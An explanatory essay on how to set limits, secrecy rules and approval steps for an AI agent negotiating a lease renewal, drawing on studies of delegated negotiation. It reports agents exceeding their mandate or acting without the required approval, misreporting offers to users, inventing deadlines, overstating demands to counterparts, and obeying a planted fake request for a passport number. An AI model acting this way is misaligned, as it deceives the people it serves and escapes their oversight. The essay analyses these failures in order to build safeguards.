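The relationship with the landlord is harder to put into numbers. The tenant could say how much extra rent she would pay to avoid a quarrel, but she may find it easier to say what the agent shouldn't do, such as threaten to move out. It is also easier to check whether the agent followed "never threaten to leave" than "be nice", and Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that general instructions about tone may have little effect.

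### Setting the limits

An agent's mandate needs more than one threshold. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that had two. They could accept offers better than the first threshold without asking, had to refuse offers worse than the second, and had to ask the principal about anything in between. The agents negotiated against a scripted counterpart in 1,435 scenarios, covering matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Depending on the model, they agreed to terms beyond the principal's limit in 1 to 26 per cent of scenarios. In 2 to 23 per cent, they accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the approval they needed. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13 per cent of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

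Liu tested 17 open-weight models with little or no extended reasoning, so the best current models may do better. But checking a deal against the mandate only requires comparing two numbers, so ordinary software can do it and block any deal outside the mandate. When Liu added such a check to one model, it removed nearly all unauthorised agreements.

Liang and Xu suggest that a check like this could also strengthen the principal's position, because it works as a credible commitment, like the fixed instructions given to Schelling's representative. But if the landlord would have settled for $1,540, learning that the software allows $1,600 will encourage him to ask for more.

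A generous limit can be expensive even if the agent respects it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), their study of consumer sales, Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets often paid more than the retail price. The tenant should therefore give her agent a target as well as a limit.

### Deciding what the agent may reveal

Liu measured how much an agent loses by revealing its limit. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret won 70 per cent of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent won nothing, because the scripted counterpart offered exactly that limit and refused to move. Liu acknowledges that this counterpart is harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit what they learn.

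The language models revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of scenarios, and all but one revealed it more often than they exceeded it. In one billing dispute, the company offered a credit of 140 dollars. The customer's agent asked for 165, but added that the customer would complain to the authorities unless they agreed on at least 145. This threat revealed the customer's limit, and they settled at 145.

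Instructions about secrecy can backfire. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) found that agents taught to describe sensitive information more abstractly discussed it more, and leaked more overall. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, recommend declining in general terms, because "I can't discuss that" gives away less than naming the subject. They also warn against remarks that weaken the principal's position without revealing a figure, such as calling a seller "pretty motivated". But none of their methods produced an agent that both kept secrets well and rarely refused reasonable requests.

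The safest way to keep information secret is to withhold it from the agent. The tenant could tell the agent it may accept 1,550 dollars, and keep the figure of 1,600 to herself or in the software that checks the deal. She would then have to be available when the landlord asks for more. She should also keep her bank statements and passport out of the agent's files. In Liu's study, some counterparts hid instructions in their messages, such as a fake compliance check that demanded a passport number, and agents obeyed in 5 to 57 per cent of those scenarios.

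### Choosing when the agent must ask

Involving a person changes how an agent behaves, which complicates the use of human approval as a safeguard. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a user. The negotiations covered seven games, including selling a bicycle, dividing 100 dollars and sharing camping supplies, and eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both agents in a negotiation ran on the same model. In half of the negotiations, one agent had a user who gave it guidance at the start, answered its questions and had to consent to the deal. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

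The researchers then tried less active users. Another model checked the transcripts for misconduct. Misconduct towards the user included misreporting an offer, claiming to have done something the agent had not, and inventing a deadline. Misconduct towards the counterpart included false statements about earlier offers and promises outside the scope of the deal. The table gives the share of negotiations with at least one instance.

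| The user | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is absent | | | 2.6% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Leaves everything to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |

Agents with an active user held out longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. They also presented a preference as a fixed demand in 17 per cent of negotiations, up from 3 per cent. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

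About half of the extra payout came from the conversation at the start, which is a good reason for a thorough interview. The gain was large in simple haggling but absent in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods. The choice of model also matters a great deal, because misconduct towards the user ranged from 1.6 per cent of negotiations with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

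In further tests by Pan and colleagues on four of the models, removing the final consent step cut misconduct towards the user from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent and barely affected payouts. This is weaker evidence against requiring approval than it seems, because an agent that doesn't have to report a deal has fewer chances to misreport it, and the user loses the chance to refuse. Letting the user read the negotiation did not reduce misconduct (13.9 per cent), though it would make a false report easier to catch. The tests also support withholding information from the agent, since payouts rose about as much when it had to learn the user's preferences by asking as when it had them from the start.

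In one negotiation over hats, books and a ball, the other side offered two hats. The agent told its user that the offer also included the ball, and the user approved. At the final confirmation, the software attached the real terms. The agent blamed the difference on "the system" and asked the user to confirm the version with the ball, but the user noticed the discrepancy and refused. The user could catch the false report because the software took the terms from the negotiation record instead of relying on the agent's account.

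Correct terms are not always enough. Another agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. The tenant's approval screen should therefore show the landlord's own words next to the exact terms. It is unclear whether real people would read them, because a language model played every user in this study.

People have limited attention for supervising agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that users sometimes tune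 out repeated requests for approval, and describes a feature that lets them approve a whole plan in advance instead.

Some people will choose to stay involved even if they gain less. In *Choose Your Agent*, 107 participants said they would want an adviser next time and 47 said they would want an agent that acted for them, although the agent that acted for them had produced the largest gains. A tenant with one lease can easily read a few messages, but a firm with thousands of suppliers has to save its attention for deals near the limit and unusual terms.

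When an agent asks the tenant for approval, the timing can also reveal information. If it answers offers up to 1,550 dollars at once but pauses over anything from 1,551 to 1,600, a landlord who has dealt with such agents will learn that a pause means there is room to negotiate. The agent can avoid this by replying to every offer the next morning, since a lease renewal can usually wait a day.

### Saying what it is, and checking its work

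The tenant's agent should tell the landlord that it is an AI system, whether or not the law requires it. The tenant may get a slightly worse deal as a result, since people tend to be a little less fair to someone they know is represented by an AI. But the landlord may well find out anyway, and if he learns that he has unknowingly been writing to software, the damage to the relationship could matter more than a few dollars of rent. The tenant can soften the effect of the disclosure by inviting him to write to her directly.

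A signed agreement is poor evidence that the agent did its job. In Liu's tests, 48 per cent of agreements involved at least one breach of the principal's limit, instructions or confidences. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) scores the result and the process separately, because an agent can get a good price by luck. In its marketplace test, the buyers' agents nearly always closed a deal but gave away almost the whole surplus. In 95 per cent of tasks, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor argued for its principal. Three newer models bargained diligently but still got poor prices about nine times in ten. Telling agents to work hard for the user helped only a little.

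*Loyal Agents* (2026) also checks whether the counterpart's reply shows that it has gained an advantage. The tenant could review the negotiation by comparing the lease with the mandate, looking up what similar flats cost and reading what the agent said in her name. Liang and Xu recommend testing, before delegating, whether the agent reaches deals that the principal would have authorised. The tenant could first run her agent against a simulated landlord a few times. This takes little effort, but an agent that performs well against a simulation may still mishandle the real landlord.

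### A mandate for the renewal

In the mandate, the tenant might explain that local landlords customarily ask for a modest rent increase at renewal, tenants mention repairs at the same time, and the two settle on a figure in between.

| Matter | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Aim | A one-year renewal with the dishwasher repaired, on good terms with the landlord |
| Opening offer | 1,520 dollars a month, with the repair |
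| Accept alone | Up to 1,550 dollars, if he agrees in writing to the repair within 30 days |
| Ask first | From 1,551 to 1,600 dollars with the repair, up to 1,560 without it, or any other change to the lease |
| Refuse | More than 1,600 dollars with the repair, or more than 1,560 without it |
| Splitting the difference | Only if his opening request is 1,580 dollars or less |
| May say | "I am an AI system negotiating for your tenant. You can write to her directly at any time." |
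| | "She has enjoyed living here, and the dishwasher has been broken since March." |
| | "I don't discuss limits, but I can offer 1,520 dollars with the repair." |
| May not say | Any limit in this mandate, her income, or how hard she would find it to move |
| | That she has another flat in view, unless she has supplied the listing |
| | That she will leave, that a term is non-negotiable or that time is short, unless she has said so |

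The tenant can keep the "Ask first" and "Refuse" rows in the checking software and tell the agent only that it must consult her about anything it isn't allowed to accept on its own.

The mandate balances warmth and secrecy. "She has enjoyed living here" is friendly, but it also suggests that she would rather not move. The landlord has probably guessed this already, so the remark barely weakens her position. "She would hate to leave" would reveal much more.

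### Price alone, or local custom too

The landlord also has a limit. A new tenant would pay 1,600 dollars a month, but the flat would stand empty for a month first, so he would average about 1,467 a month over the year. He would therefore accept as little as 1,467 from the present tenant, or 1,492 if he has to fix the dishwasher.

An agent that bargains on price alone uses local listings to work out what an empty month would cost the landlord. It tells him the figure, says the tenant will leave unless he cuts the rent, and gets 1,490. Nobody mentions the dishwasher. An agent that follows the tenant's mandate waits for the landlord to ask for 1,560, offers 1,520 with the dishwasher repaired, and agrees to 1,540.

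| Agent | Rent | Dishwasher | Tenant gains per month | Landlord gains per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises price alone | 1,490 | Broken | 70 | 23 |
| Respects custom | 1,540 | Repaired | 60 | 48 |
| Bargains hard, but knows about the repair | 1,515 | Repaired | 85 | 23 |

The last row shows that much of the benefit comes from information rather than manners. A tough agent that knew about the dishwasher would gain the tenant 15 dollars a month more than the agent that maximises price alone, at no cost to the landlord. That is more than the 10-dollar difference between the first two agents.

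An agent that pursues only a better price can also fail outright. If the landlord calls its bluff, the tenant has to move or admit that the threat was empty. One of Liu's rule-based agents never conceded, and the counterpart walked away in 97 per cent of scenarios.

The agent that respects custom fails in different ways. If the landlord opens at 1,680 and the agent splits the difference with its own offer of 1,520, the rent comes to 1,600 and the tenant gains nothing, which is why the mandate restricts splitting the difference. The custom may also be out of date. If rents nearby have fallen to 1,450, a tenant who accepts a customary increase overpays. The agent may also mistake another city's custom for the local one because of the text it draws on, so the tenant should describe the local custom herself or have the agent ask about it.

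### A go-between after the deal

The tenant and the landlord may still have missed a better deal. Yang and Nyarko tested a remedy that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985, in which a neutral third party looks for improvements after the two sides have settled. They call this third party an information fiduciary, meaning someone who can receive private information from both sides and may not use it against them.

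In one experiment, 344 American adults recruited online negotiated in pairs. One person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who was buying it. Participants received 3 dollars, plus up to 3 more depending on how good the final agreement was for them. In one group, the first agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes and then drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

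Both people accepted the draft in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group, and also considered it fairer. The drafts did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added terms such as payment dates, who would handle the transfer, and guarantees about the domain.

Timing helps explain why people confided in the model. A buyer who needs the domain urgently hides this while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can admit it safely, and may learn that he wants a quick sale too. The study relied on what people said about their deals and didn't measure what the deals were worth to them. The control group also wasn't interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention, or from hearing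 that the new offer was good for both sides.

Yang and Nyarko did not test an intermediary that leaks or takes sides, but the rent example suggests what would happen. Suppose the tenant tells the model that she would have paid 1,600 dollars, and the landlord finds out. He can't raise this year's rent, because the first agreement stands unless both agree to replace it, but he can ask for 1,600 next year. The first agreement therefore protects people who sell a domain once much better than people who will bargain again.

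A biased intermediary would be harder to detect. Suppose ending the lease in summer is worth $30 a month to the landlord and costs the tenant $5. A fair proposal would lower her rent by $17.50, so that each gains $12.50. A biased one could lower it by $6, which gives her $1 and him $24. She would still be right to accept, and since she never sees his interview, she wouldn't know that she could have gained more. Her veto protects her from a worse deal but not from an unfair share of the improvement. An auditor could look for bias by swapping the two interviews and checking whether the gains swap too.

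Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can owe such loyalty. Yang and Nyarko cite Khan and Pozen's objection that a platform's duty to its users conflicts with its duty to shareholders, and Tuch's reply that the law often deals with people who serve several principals. The objection seems strongest when only one side pays the go-between. For example, a tenant would have good reason to distrust one that earns its fees from landlords.

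### Does restraint cost the tenant money?

In the rent example, the tough agent that knows about the repair gains the tenant 25 dollars a month more than the one that respects custom. If other people's agents bargain the tough way, an agent that respects custom may lose to them. Li and Shi cite Anthropic, which trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents and found that this contributed to dishonesty. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but "less able to negotiate good deals".

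The tactics that people resent most may not be the ones that earn the most. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents that opened with more ambitious offers tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.39). Presenting preferences as fixed demands made little difference (0.08), and misconduct made essentially none. Most bargaining customs allow an ambitious opening offer. However, the agents negotiated with copies of themselves, and a person might be easier to fool.

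Reputation can also make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a landlord who resents how a tenant bargained this year will leave her no gain in later years. If she stays for two years, hard bargaining is better for her unless the chance of causing that resentment is above 59 per cent. If she stays for four, the threshold falls to 39 per cent. A tenant who is about to leave town has much less to lose, but her agent's developer still has a reputation to protect, because landlords who meet the same agent repeatedly will learn what to expect from it.

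Restraint can also depend on the other side's conduct. The mandate already allows the agent to split the difference only after a reasonable opening request, and norm-adaptive policies apply the same idea to standards of fairness. Under such a rule, a landlord who opens at 1,680 gains nothing from the tenant's restraint. But he may be new to letting and not know the custom, so it would be sensible for the agent, before it becomes tougher, to say that increases nearby are usually about 50 dollars and ask whether he has a reason for a larger one.

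If the landlord has an agent too, the two agents can agree on a protocol before either makes an offer. Each would identify its principal and prove what it is authorized to sign. Each would ignore claims about a rival tenant or another flat unless a document supported them. Both principals could read the full record, and a go-between would get one chance to improve the deal. An agent would then gain nothing by inventing a rival, even if neither shame nor future dealings deterred it. The American Arbitration Association's proposed standard for recording legal terms could serve as one part of this protocol.

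However, a platform that depends on landlords might write the protocol in their favour. If the protocol also let landlords' agents see one another's rents, it could help landlords keep rents high. The protocol would do little for a tenant who negotiates in person with a landlord's agent, unless she could read and use the same record. Since neither agent could prove how much its principal wants the lease, both would still make less generous offers than their principals would accept.
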